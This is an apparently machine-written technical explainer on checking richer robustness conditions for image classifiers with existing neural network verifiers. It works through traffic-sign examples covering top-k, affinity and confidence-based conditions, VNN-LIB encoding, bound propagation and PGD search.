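# Checking richer robustness conditions on a classifier's outputs with existing neural network verifiers

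## What a verifier checks, and why richer conditions cause difficulty

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about how a trained network behaves. The network is usually a classifier, which assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Even if a classifier is accurate on average, changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can flip the predicted class. Attack programs search for such changes, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a region, even when there are too many inputs to test one by one.

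*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Verifiers therefore cannot prove that a classifier is correct and instead prove narrower properties. The most studied is that small changes to the input do not change the predicted class. Users often want richer properties, for instance that the network stays confident, or that its mistakes stay within a harmless group of classes. Existing verifiers handle the simple property well but are awkward to use for the richer ones.

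### From pixels to a class

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and, in the hidden layers, applies a non-linear activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, using an operation called argmax.

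In an invented example, a classifier sorts traffic signs into four classes: speed limits of 30, 50 and 80, and stop. Its logits, in that order, are y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄. For one photograph of a 30 sign, the logits are (4, 3, 1, 0), so the network predicts "30".

Softmax turns logits into percentages. The confidence in class t is

confidence(t) = 100 · exp(yₜ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₘ)),

where m is the number of classes. For the 30 sign this gives 69.6% for "30", 25.6% for "50", 3.5% for "80" and 1.3% for "stop". The name shouldn't mislead: 69.6% is a normalised score, and nothing in the formula makes it the chance that the network is right. Since the exponential function always rises and all classes share one denominator, the class with the largest logit also has the highest confidence. A question about the predicted class alone therefore never needs softmax. A question about confidence does,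 and exponentials are much harder for verifiers than linear inequalities.

### The query

A verification query combines a network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q. The verifier has to settle whether

for every x, if P(x) then Q(N(x)).

The input condition usually covers every input within a distance ε of one fixed input x*, called the seed input. This region is called the ε-ball. Under the most common measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The ε-ball is therefore a box in which each pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) aims to check richer output conditions with unmodified verifiers. It gives an example with ε = 16/255, or sixteen steps on a brightness scale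 of 255.

Standard local robustness is the query whose output condition keeps the seed's class:

for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x*).

For the 30 sign the right-hand side is already known, so the output condition unfolds into "y₁ > y₂ and y₁ > y₃ and y₁ > y₄". Each of these inequalities is an atom, meaning one linear inequality over the logits. The negation of the output condition is the violation formula, here "y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₁". (A tie counts as a violation in this version.)

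A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and whose logits satisfy the violation formula, or tries to prove that none exists. It may also stop without an answer. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) checked two networks that diagnose faults in a satellite's reaction wheels. Each network had one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, and the verifier always reached a verdict, which is not guaranteed for larger networks.

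### Three ways to go about it

A verifier is sound if every query it reports as "proved" holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every query that holds and finds a real counterexample for every query that does not. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because an unsound verifier can report a false query as proved, while an incomplete one may only leave some queries undecided.

Constraint solvers treat the whole query as one system of constraints and check whether any assignment of numbers satisfies it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, Marabou. The network's weighted sums are linear equations, which linear programming handles well. The ReLUs are harder because each has two cases, one where its output equals its input and one where its output is zero. Marabou picks a ReLU and considers both cases, then splits again inside each case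 until only linear constraints remain. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations. To avoid visiting most of them, Marabou keeps computing ranges for the neurons' values, which often rule out one of a ReLU's cases immediately. The procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but slow on big ones. Richer output conditions fit naturally because they are just more constraints, and a user can add them in a few lines of Python.

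Bound propagation, the core of the verifier αβ-CROWN, computes bounds instead of solving the system exactly. To rule out "y₂ ≥ y₁", it computes a guaranteed lower bound on y₁ − y₂ over the entire ε-ball. If that bound is positive, the atom is impossible. It gets the bound by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, the ReLU's graph lies above zero and below the line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). Propagating these enclosures through all the layers gives one linear bound in terms of the pixels, which graphics processors compute very fast. However, the bound is loose, so it may be negative even when the true minimum of y₁ − y₂ is positive, which produces a false alarm.

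Branch-and-bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem on the sign of one ReLU's input. The ReLU is then exactly linear in each half, which tightens the bounds. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a network with two inputs must keep its output at −2.5 or above. The first bound is 2.1 below the requirement, but the accompanying counterexample is not real. The verifier splits the problem, gets false alarms in both halves, and splits each again. Two of the four pieces now have bounds 0.4 above the requirement and need no further work. A third still gives a false alarm, and the fourth contains a real counterexample, which ends the search. In the worst case, splitting continues until every piece is linear, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. In *Beta-CROWN*,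 Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) made it faster by including the splits in the bound computation, and report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over versions that call a linear programming solver.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) only looks for counterexamples. It starts at a random point in the ε-ball and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Then it moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

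x ← projection of (x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)) onto the ε-ball.

The experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) repeated the PGD attack from 100,000 random starting points around each example, until the loss levelled off. Even a search on that scale cannot prove robustness, but an attack takes much less compute than a proof, so it makes sense to run one first. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier built as a baseline for the field's annual competition, runs PGD, then tries bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question.

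### Two input files

The competition is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, and its organisers have done much to settle what a verifier takes as input. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where αβ-CROWN took first place, entrants receive the network as an ONNX file and the condition as a VNN-LIB file. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a general format for trained networks. VNN-LIB is a small logical language in which variables beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and variables beginning with Y for its outputs. In the notation of version 1.0, the file for the 30 sign would look roughly like this, taking ε = 0.06 and a first pixel of brightness 0.5:

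```
; input condition, one line for each pixel
(assert (and (<= 0.44 X0) (<= X0 0.56)))
...
; violation formula (Y0 is the logit of "30")
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3)))
```

In the VNN-LIB file, each operator comes before its arguments, and variables are numbered from zero. The file does not refer to the network, which the verifier reads from the ONNX file. The last line contains the violation formula, which is the negation of the output condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that users have to do this negation by hand. Because the condition is negated, "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no input satisfies the file's constraints, so the robustness condition holds, while "sat" comes with a counterexample. According to the same paper, a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics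 takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

Papers disagree about how much version 1.0 can express. Afzal and colleagues write that it supports any Boolean combination of linear constraints, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it lacked. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who define its successor in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that the new version has the same connectives, comparisons and arithmetic as the old. The accounts most likely differ because, as Roy and colleagues explain, version 1.0 never had a formal syntax and the tools implemented incompatible variants of it, so what a user could write depended partly on the verifier.

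### Where richer conditions get stuck

A verifier may accept a formula without handling it well. Afzal and colleagues observe that most leading verifiers perform best when the output condition is a plain "and" or a plain "or" of atoms. For example, the violation formula for standard robustness is an "or" of three atoms, so the verifier can compute lower bounds on y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃ and y₁ − y₄ separately. If all three bounds are positive, the proof is complete.

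Now suppose the designers of the sign classifier can live with "50" as an answer for the 30 sign, but not with "80" or "stop". The violation formula becomes

(y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₂) or (y₄ ≥ y₁ and y₄ ≥ y₂).

Suppose one input in the ε-ball produces the logits (3, 1, 2, 0) and another produces (1, 3, 2, 0). Neither is a violation, because "80" comes second both times. But y₃ ≥ y₂ holds at the first input and y₃ ≥ y₁ holds at the second, so no bound on either atom alone over the whole ball can exclude the first bracket. The verifier must split the ball or reason about the two atoms together. PGD has a related problem. If it increases y₃ − y₁, it may well end at an input where "50" has by far the highest logit, which is harmless. It should instead increase the smaller of y₃ − y₁ and y₃ − y₂, and someone has to program that objective. Formulas with more levels of "and" and "or" multiply the work.

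Why not simply teach the verifier to handle such formulas? Afzal and colleagues give five practical obstacles:

1. Changing a verifier's code takes a deep understanding of its implementation, and a tool like αβ-CROWN is hard going for an outsider.
2. Some commercial verifiers don't publish their code at all. (PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, is closed source.)
3. Even with the code at hand, adapting it to each new form of condition takes time and invites errors.
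4. Constraint solvers such as Marabou accept the condition directly, but whoever relies on this is tied to one solver.
5. PGD cannot always be applied directly when the output condition is complex.

These reasons are arguments rather than measurements, and some are stronger than others. Modifying a verifier's code would take less work overall if its own developers did it once for everyone, and VNN-LIB 2.0 may encourage them to. Being tied to Marabou matters more the further other verifiers outperform it on the network in question. Losing PGD seems the most serious problem, since PGD finds counterexamples with the least computation. Afzal and colleagues respond by leaving the verifier unchanged and encoding the condition in the network as a few added layers, whose single output the verifier compares with a constant.

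This effort is worthwhile only if standard robustness does not already cover what we want to check. Suppose the ε-ball around the 30 sign contains a slightly altered photograph with logits (3, 3.4, 1, 0). The network's confidence is then 55.7% for "50" and 37.4% for "30". The atom y₁ > y₂ fails, so the verifier reports a counterexample and the network counts as not robust at this seed.

Whether this verdict is right depends on how the car uses the classifier's output. If the car obeys the top class, it will drive at 50 through a 30 zone, and the verdict is right. If it ignores any reading below 60% confidence and keeps to the last limit that met this threshold, the same photograph does no harm. An engineer mainly worried about a speed sign being mistaken for a stop sign might also accept this output, because "30" and "50" are still the top two classes and "stop" is at 1.9%. Real networks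 also make such low-confidence errors. Afzal and colleagues show a picture of a horse, recognised with 85.6% confidence, that a perturbation within 16/255 turns into a "deer" at only 24.1%. Standard robustness can also be too lenient. Logits of (3.1, 3, 1, 0) would pass, although confidence in "30" has dropped from 69.6% to 48.3% and a shift of 0.1 in one logit would erase its lead. The network and the ε-ball are the same in all of these judgements, and only the output condition Q differs.

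## Writing the condition: the grammar and conditions on the ranking of classes

To hand any of these judgements to a verifier, an engineer has to write Q as a formula over the logits. Afzal and colleagues define a small grammar for such formulas:

```
LE ::= c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₘyₘ + b
CC ::= confidence(t) ≤ b | confidence(t) ≥ b | confidence(t) < b | confidence(t) > b
PC ::= PC and PC | PC or PC | CC | LE > 0 | LE ≥ 0
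```

The sign "::=" means "can take the form", and the vertical bar separates alternatives. LE is a linear expression, a weighted sum of the logits plus a constant, with real weights. CC is a confidence constraint, which compares the confidence in a class t with a positive constant. PC, the post-condition, is the output condition. It is either a single constraint or several joined by "and" and "or", nested to any depth.

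The atom y₁ > y₂ fits the grammar as y₁ − y₂ > 0. With other constants, the same rule covers more than a comparison of two classes. For example, y₁ − y₂ − 0.5 > 0 requires "30" to lead "50" by more than half a point.

### Why there is no "not"

The grammar has no "not", but the negation of any condition can be rewritten without it. The negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", and the negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B". Applying these rules repeatedly leaves "not" only in front of single comparisons, which can be negated directly. The negation of LE > 0 is −LE ≥ 0, which is another atom, and the negation of "confidence below 60%" is "confidence at least 60%". The violation formula, which is the negation of a condition, can therefore be written in the grammar too.

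Take the sign classifier whose designers accept "50" for the 30 sign but not "80" or "stop". The violation formula was

(y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₂) or (y₄ ≥ y₁ and y₄ ≥ y₂),

and negating it gives the output condition

(y₁ > y₃ or y₂ > y₃) and (y₁ > y₄ or y₂ > y₄).

Other connectives reduce to these in the same way. "If A then B" becomes "not A or B", and an equation becomes two inequalities. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026), the first author's doctoral thesis, gives a variant of the grammar that also allows "not" in front of an atom. This is convenient but adds no expressive power.

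### What the linear part can describe

If we set aside the confidence constraints for now, a condition defines a region in the four-dimensional space of the sign classifier's logits. An atom defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Joining atoms with "and" intersects their half-spaces, which gives a convex polyhedron, while joining with "or" takes the union.

*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) proves that any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" describes a finite union of polyhedra. The proof pushes the negations inwards as above and rewrites the result in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of brackets that each contain only "and", so each bracket describes one polyhedron. The theorem covers non-strict inequalities (≤ and ≥), and strict ones only remove faces from the polyhedra. Conversely, any finite union of polyhedra can be written in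 this form by joining the inequalities of each polyhedron with "and" and the resulting brackets with "or".

The "or" is necessary because no single polyhedron can describe a condition such as "30" or "50" having the highest logit. The logits (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 2, 0) both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5, 2, 0), does not, because "80" has the highest logit there. A polyhedron is convex, so any polyhedron that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint.

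A formula built from linear inequalities cannot exactly describe a region with a curved boundary. With three or more classes, "confidence above 60%" is such a region, so the grammar needs a separate rule for confidence, and a later step has to approximate it. Rewriting a formula in DNF can also make it much longer. An "and" of n brackets with two atoms each can turn into up to 2ⁿ brackets, so a short formula may describe a very large number of polyhedra.

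This language is the quantifier-free part of linear real arithmetic. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) also bases a specification language for networks on linear real arithmetic, reasoning that it covers many of the properties people care about.

### Facts about the seed become constants

The grammar refers only to the logits of the perturbed input x. It can still express robustness, which compares x with the seed, because the seed is fixed. Running the network once on the 30 sign gives the logits (4, 3, 1, 0), so the seed's class ("30"), its two highest classes ("30" and "50") and its confidence (69.6%) are all constants. Any part of a condition that depends only on the seed is therefore true or false before the verifier starts, and the engineer can simplify the formula accordingly.

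Each formula applies to only one seed, so each photograph needs its own. Formulas of this kind also cannot express a condition that compares two inputs when both vary.

### Keeping the top k classes

Some photographs have no single right label. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of an image that shows two kinds of subject, so the choice between their labels is arbitrary. Forcing a classifier to separate such classes by a safety margin makes little sense. For the same reason, researchers often score image classifiers by top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label has one of the k highest logits.

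Leino and Fredrikson write Fᵏ(x) for the set of classes whose logit at x is at least as large as the k-th highest. A network is top-k robust at the seed if this set never changes:

for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x*).

The classes in the set can be in any order. For the 30 sign, F²(x*) is {30, 50}, so "50" may rank above "30" as long as neither "80" nor "stop" ranks above either of them.

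A different guarantee is that one given label stays in the top k. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how defences against attackers who alter one patch of an image certify this. They bound how low the label's score can fall and how high each other label's score can rise. The label stays in the top k if fewer than k others can match its score. The natural label to protect is the true one, but Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody knows the true label of a new image after deployment. Protecting the predicted label instead defeats the purpose, since any of the top k might be right. They therefore treat all k classes alike.

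The violation formula for top-k robustness is short. Write T for the seed's set Fᵏ(x*), a constant with k classes in it. If every class in T has a higher logit than every class outside, then T is the top k. If some class i outside T has reached some class j inside, then T cannot be the top k any more, since j would be in and i out. So a violation is

yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for some i outside T and some j in T.

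There are m − k choices for i and k choices for j, which makes an "or" of k(m − k) atoms. With 1,000 classes and k = 5 that is 4,975. For the 30 sign and k = 2 there are four:

y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₂ or y₄ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₂.

At the altered photograph with logits (3, 3.4, 1, 0), all four conditions are false. The predicted class has changed, but the top two classes are still the same pair, so this photograph is not a counterexample to top-2 robustness. Because the formula only joins these conditions with "or", a verifier can treat it like standard robustness, without added layers.

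The formula that Afzal and colleagues print needs correcting before use, because it lets i range over all classes other than j, including those in T. For the 30 sign it would then contain both y₁ > y₂ and y₂ > y₁. One of these is true at any input without a tie, including the seed, so every network would fail. Their count of (m − k)·k atoms, and their proof, where i comes from outside the top k, show that they meant i to range only over classes outside T. The proof also contains a smaller error, the claim that a class i that beats some j in T must itself enter the top k. With logits (0, 3, 2, 1), "stop" beats "30" but comes only third. The conclusion still holds, because "30" has dropped out of the top k.

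### Top-k robustness is not a weakening

Top-2 robustness is not necessarily easier to achieve than standard robustness, even though top-2 accuracy is easier to achieve than top-1 accuracy. Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with three classes, where the leader is far ahead and the other two are close together. Within the ε-ball, no class can overtake the leader, but the third can overtake the second, so the network is robust in the standard sense but not top-2 robust.

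The same thing happens in the sign classifier with the logits (3, 1, 2, 0). The prediction is still "30", but the top two classes are now "30" and "80". The photograph with logits (3, 3.4, 1, 0) keeps the same top two classes but changes the top one. Neither condition implies the other, so a network's results can get worse when we switch from standard to top-2 robustness.

Relaxed top-K robustness repairs this. Its definition is

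for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x*) for some k ≤ K.

Since k = 1 is always among the options, every network that is robust in the standard sense passes. The violation formula has to say that all K options fail, so it joins K of the earlier formulas with "and". This is conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of brackets that contain only "or". For the 30 sign and K = 2 it is

(y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₁) and (y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₂ or y₄ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₂).

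At (3, 3.4, 1, 0) the first bracket is true, because "50" has overtaken "30", but the second is false. The condition holds there.

In this small case, if "50" has reached "30" and "80" has reached "50", then "80" has also reached "30", so the formula reduces to "y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₁". In words, only the seed's runner-up may overtake the winner. The same simplification works for K = 2 with any number of classes, but from K = 3 on, a mixture of "and" and "or" remains. With ten classes and K = 3, the brackets contain 9, 16 and 21 atoms, or 46 in all, and multiplying the formula out into DNF gives 3,024 brackets before any simplification.

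The printed definition of relaxed top-K robustness lets k differ from one perturbed input to the next. But Leino and Fredrikson explain it as meaning that a point is top-k robust for some k, which fixes one k for the whole ball, and their proof for the networks they build does the same. Suppose two inputs in the ball have outputs (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 3.4, 1, 0). The first keeps the original top class and the second keeps the original top two, so both satisfy the printed definition, but neither k = 1 nor k = 2 works for both. The formula of Afzal and colleagues follows the printed definition, so a "proved" verdict does not guarantee that a single set of classes stays on top throughout the ball. That guarantee can be checked by running the top-k query separately for each k up to K, and it holds if any one of them succeeds.

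### Affinity robustness

Relaxed top-K robustness tolerates any confusion among the seed's top classes, whatever they are. If "stop" happened to be the runner-up for some photograph of a 30 sign, relaxed top-2 robustness would let the network read "stop". Affinity robustness, also due to Leino and Fredrikson, adds a list of groups of classes that the network may confuse:

for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then there are a number k and a group S with Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x*) and Fᵏ(x*) contained in S.

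Whether Fᵏ(x*) fits into a group depends only on the seed, so the engineer can settle it in advance. What remains is an "and" of the top-k violation formulas for those k whose set fits into at least one group. Let the groups be {30, 50, 80} and {stop}. The seed's sets are {30}, {30, 50} and {30, 50, 80} for k = 1, 2 and 3, and all of them fit. The formula therefore consists of the two brackets above and a third,

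(y₄ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₂ or y₄ ≥ y₃).

At (3, 3.4, 1, 0) the second and third brackets are false, and affinity robustness holds there too. The formula can be simplified by hand to "y₄ ≥ y₁ or (y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₄ ≥ y₂)". So a violation occurs if "stop" scores at least as high as "30", or if "80" scores at least as high as "30" and "stop" scores at least as high as "50".

The table applies the four conditions to some possible logits in the ε-ball.

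| Logits (30, 50, 80, stop) | Standard | Top-2 | Relaxed top-2 | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3.4, 1, 0) | violated | holds | holds | holds |
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | holds | violated | holds | holds |
| (1, 3, 2, 0) | violated | violated | violated | holds |
| (2, 0, 3, 1) | violated | violated | violated | violated |

These are verdicts on single inputs. The network has the property at this seed only if every input in the ball passes.

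In the last row, affinity robustness fails even though the network reads "80", which is in the group with "30", because "stop" has pushed "50" out of the top three. Groups can also have no effect. If the experts had grouped "30" with "80" only, {30} would be the only one of the seed's sets to fit in the group, and the condition for this seed would be the same as standard robustness. That group would permit "80" only for seeds whose ranking puts "80" directly behind "30". Afzal and colleagues illustrate the condition with handwritten digits and the groups {1, 7, 9}, {2, 7}, {0, 8}, {4, 8}, {3, 5} and {6}, and say these allow a 7 to be read as 1, 2 or 9. That is too generous, because if 9 is the runner-up for a given 7, reading it as 2 is a violation.

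An engineer who wants a list of permitted answers can directly require the top class to be in a set A. The condition is violated if some class outside A has a logit at least as high as every class in A, which is the formula used earlier for the designers who accept "50". Afzal proposes this condition, with A chosen by a vote of other classifiers, and calls it incomparable with affinity robustness. That is correct when the two conditions use different sets. If A is also the only group that contains the seed's class, affinity robustness is stricter, and the last row of the table fails it but passes the permitted-set condition.

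### Which condition implies which

Afzal arranges the conditions in a hierarchy, in which standard robustness implies affinity robustness, which implies relaxed top-K robustness. Each implication needs an assumption. The first requires every class to belong to at least one group, even if it is the only member. If the seed's class has no group, no k qualifies, and the affinity condition fails even at the seed. The second requires K to be at least as large as any k that the affinity condition uses. The third row of the table shows a case where K is too small, because the affinity verdict depends on k = 3 and relaxed top-2 stops at k = 2.

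Top-k robustness implies relaxed top-K robustness whenever k ≤ K. For k between 2 and m − 1, it neither implies standard robustness nor follows from it.

### Networks that certify themselves

Leino and Fredrikson did not use a verifier. They extended an earlier design, the GloRo Net (globally robust network), which has one extra output that means "I reject this input". The design relies on Lipschitz constants. For two classes j and i, the constant Kⱼᵢ limits how much the difference yⱼ − yᵢ can change per unit of distance in the input. Within the ball, then, class i can gain at most ε·Kⱼᵢ on class j. For each k, the network computes

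mᵏ(x) = the smallest value of yⱼ − yᵢ − ε·Kⱼᵢ, for j in the top k and i outside.

If mᵏ(x) is positive, no allowed perturbation can move an outside class into the top k, so the point is top-k robust. The network takes the largest mᵏ(x) over all k ≤ K and outputs "reject" if that value is negative. The affinity version considers only those k whose top-k set fits into a group. These checks take hardly more computation than an ordinary run of the network. However, the constants come from a crude upper bound, a product over the layers, so the network may reject points that are robust. Training includes the certificate in its objective, which pushes the network towards large margins.

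They tested the design on satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) and on two collections of small photographs with many classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives a certificate and the right label is in the certified set.

| Images | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | standard | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
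| EuroSAT | affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | affinity: official superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-Imagenet | standard | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-Imagenet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain follows from the definition, because a set of three labels is more likely to include the right one than a single label is. Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge this but argue that the training objective also helps. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave an ordinary top-1 certificate to 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. The sets it certified also tended to make sense, with 78% falling inside one of the dataset's 20 superclasses, each of which groups five related classes, even though the network was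 not trained to do this.

Leino and Fredrikson also tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that earlier work had approached with formal verification. It tells an unmanned aircraft to turn hard left, left, right or hard right, or to fly straight on. The groups were the pairs of neighbouring instructions. The older method took 7.6 hours on average for each point it certified, and ran out of time after 12 hours on 16% of points. The affinity network rejected 19.5% of points and needed a single pass. The two methods solve different problems, however, because Leino and Fredrikson trained a new network, on synthetic data, to be easy to certify, whereas a verifier has to work with the network it is given. Afzal and colleagues keep the definitions but return to the harder problem of verifying a given network.

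### Ties, the choice of k, and who draws up the groups

The definitions above treat a tie as a violation. If "30" and "50" share the highest logit, 3, then F¹(x) contains both classes and no longer equals {30}. The violation formula therefore needs "≥". Afzal and colleagues use ">" in the formulas for top-k and relaxed top-K robustness and "≥" in the one for affinity, and their proofs assume that the two sets have equal size, which excludes such ties.

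A deployed classifier has to choose one class, and in Bollig's definition it chooses the one with the lowest number. A tie between "30" and "50" therefore goes to "30", which is harmless for a 30 sign and wrong for a 50 sign. It is safer to write the violation with "≥" than with ">", because with ">" the verifier could miss that error, while with "≥" it would at worst report a harmless tie. The choice hardly matters for bound propagation, since a positive lower bound on y₁ − y₂ excludes both versions.

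A tie at the seed is harder to handle. For logits of (4, 3, 3, 0), F² contains three classes, and top-2 robustness would require "50" and "80" to stay exactly level throughout the ball, so the user should choose another k. Even without ties, a good k comes just before a large gap in the ranking. The 30 sign's logits fall by 1, then 2, then 1, so the top-2 set is the easiest to keep. Choosing k separately for each seed after looking at its logits is fine for describing one image, but it overstates the network's robustness when the results are added up. Relaxed top-K robustness makes this choice explicit and limits k to at most K. K must be well below the number of classes, m, because every network satisfies the condition when K = m, since the set of all classes never changes.

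Choosing affinity groups requires judging which mistakes matter, and no formula can do that. Leino and Fredrikson took the groups for CIFAR-100 from the dataset's hierarchy. For EuroSAT, they proposed groups after studying test images that the standard network had rejected, many of which showed a highway crossing farmland or a river that looked like a road. The groups are sensible, but the gains of 5 and 7 percentage points were measured on the same test images used to choose the groups, so those figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

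Afzal uses votes from other classifiers instead of an expert to decide which labels are acceptable, but the votes are sometimes wrong. For handwritten digits, a label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine networks output it. Afzal then checked the counterexamples for one small network by eye. Of the 48 that passed the vote, 13 were real mistakes, and of the 647 that failed it, 44 were acceptable.

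Groups also make confusions symmetric. A group that contains "30" and "50" allows a 30 sign to be read as 50 and a 50 sign to be read as 30, although only the first error makes the car drive too fast. Since each query belongs to one seed, an engineer can use a different list of groups for each class, and so accept "30" for a 50 sign but not the reverse.

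## Conditions on confidence, and how softmax is replaced by linear constraints

Conditions on ranking do not depend on how far ahead the top class is. The altered photograph of the 30 sign has logits (3, 3.4, 1, 0), so the network classifies it as "50" with only 55.7% confidence. Afzal and colleagues define three conditions that take confidence into account. They are easy to state using softmax, but a verifier for linear constraints cannot check any of them exactly.

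### Relaxed robustness, strong robustness and smoothness

Relaxed robustness treats a changed class as a violation only if the network is confident in it. For a threshold τ chosen by the user, it requires that

for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x*), or the top class at x has confidence below τ.

Afzal and colleagues show an image of an aeroplane that the network classifies correctly with 88.9% confidence. A perturbation within 16/255 changes the classification to "automobile" with 22.1% confidence. All counterexamples for this image have low confidence, so the network fails standard robustness on it but passes relaxed robustness at τ = 80%.

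Strong robustness demands more than standard robustness. It has two thresholds, τ₁ > τ₂, and applies to seeds whose confidence is at least τ₁:

for every x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x*), and the seed's class has confidence above τ₂ at x.

A seed with confidence below τ₁ passes automatically, which the engineer can tell before running the verifier. With τ₁ = 60% and τ₂ = 30%, the condition applies to the 30 sign. The altered photograph violates it because the class changes, even though confidence in "30" is still above τ₂ at 37.4%. In another example from the paper, the class stays the same but confidence in "ship" falls from 96.2% to 22.2%.

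Smoothness requires confidence in the seed's class to stay within τ percentage points of its value at the seed. At τ = 25 the altered photograph fails because confidence in "30" has dropped by 32.3 points. The paper's first version, *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025), includes an example with larger changes. The network recognises a truck with 51.0% confidence, and perturbations within 16/255 raise that confidence to as much as 96.6% and lower it to as little as 3.7%.

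The table applies the three definitions to possible logits in the ε-ball of the 30 sign.

| Logits (30, 50, 80, stop) | Top class | Confidence in "30" | Relaxed, 80% | Strong, 30% | Smoothness, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3.4, 1, 0) | "50", 55.7% | 37.4% | holds | violated | violated |
| (3.1, 3, 1, 0) | "30", 48.3% | 48.3% | holds | holds | holds |
| (6, 2, 1, 0) | "30", 97.3% | 97.3% | holds | holds | violated |
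| (3, 3.1, 0, −1) | "50", 50.9% | 46.0% | holds | violated | holds |
| (1, 4, 0, 0) | "50", 92.0% | 4.6% | violated | violated | violated |

For a seed above τ₁, strong robustness implies standard robustness, which implies relaxed robustness. Smoothness does not fit into this order. The third row fails smoothness although the network has become more confident in the right answer, and the fourth row passes although the network has changed its answer. Smoothness guarantees that the class stays the same only if it keeps confidence in that class above 50%, because no other class can then have higher confidence. For the 30 sign, this requires τ to be at most 19.6 points.

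### Limits on logits and on the rate of change

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) contains forerunners of strong robustness and smoothness. Afzal and colleagues summarise its strong condition as requiring the logit of the seed's class to stay above a threshold. This is a single atom, such as y₁ ≥ 3.5, and needs no approximation.

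However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (1, 0, −2, −3) give "30" the same 69.6% confidence as the seed but fail this test, while (4, 3.9, 3.8, 3.7) pass it at 28.9%. A logit threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence threshold if the car's software acts on percentages.

The forerunner of smoothness is Lipschitz robustness, which limits how fast each logit can change:

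|yᵢ(x) − yᵢ(x*)| ≤ L · dist(x*, x) for every class i.

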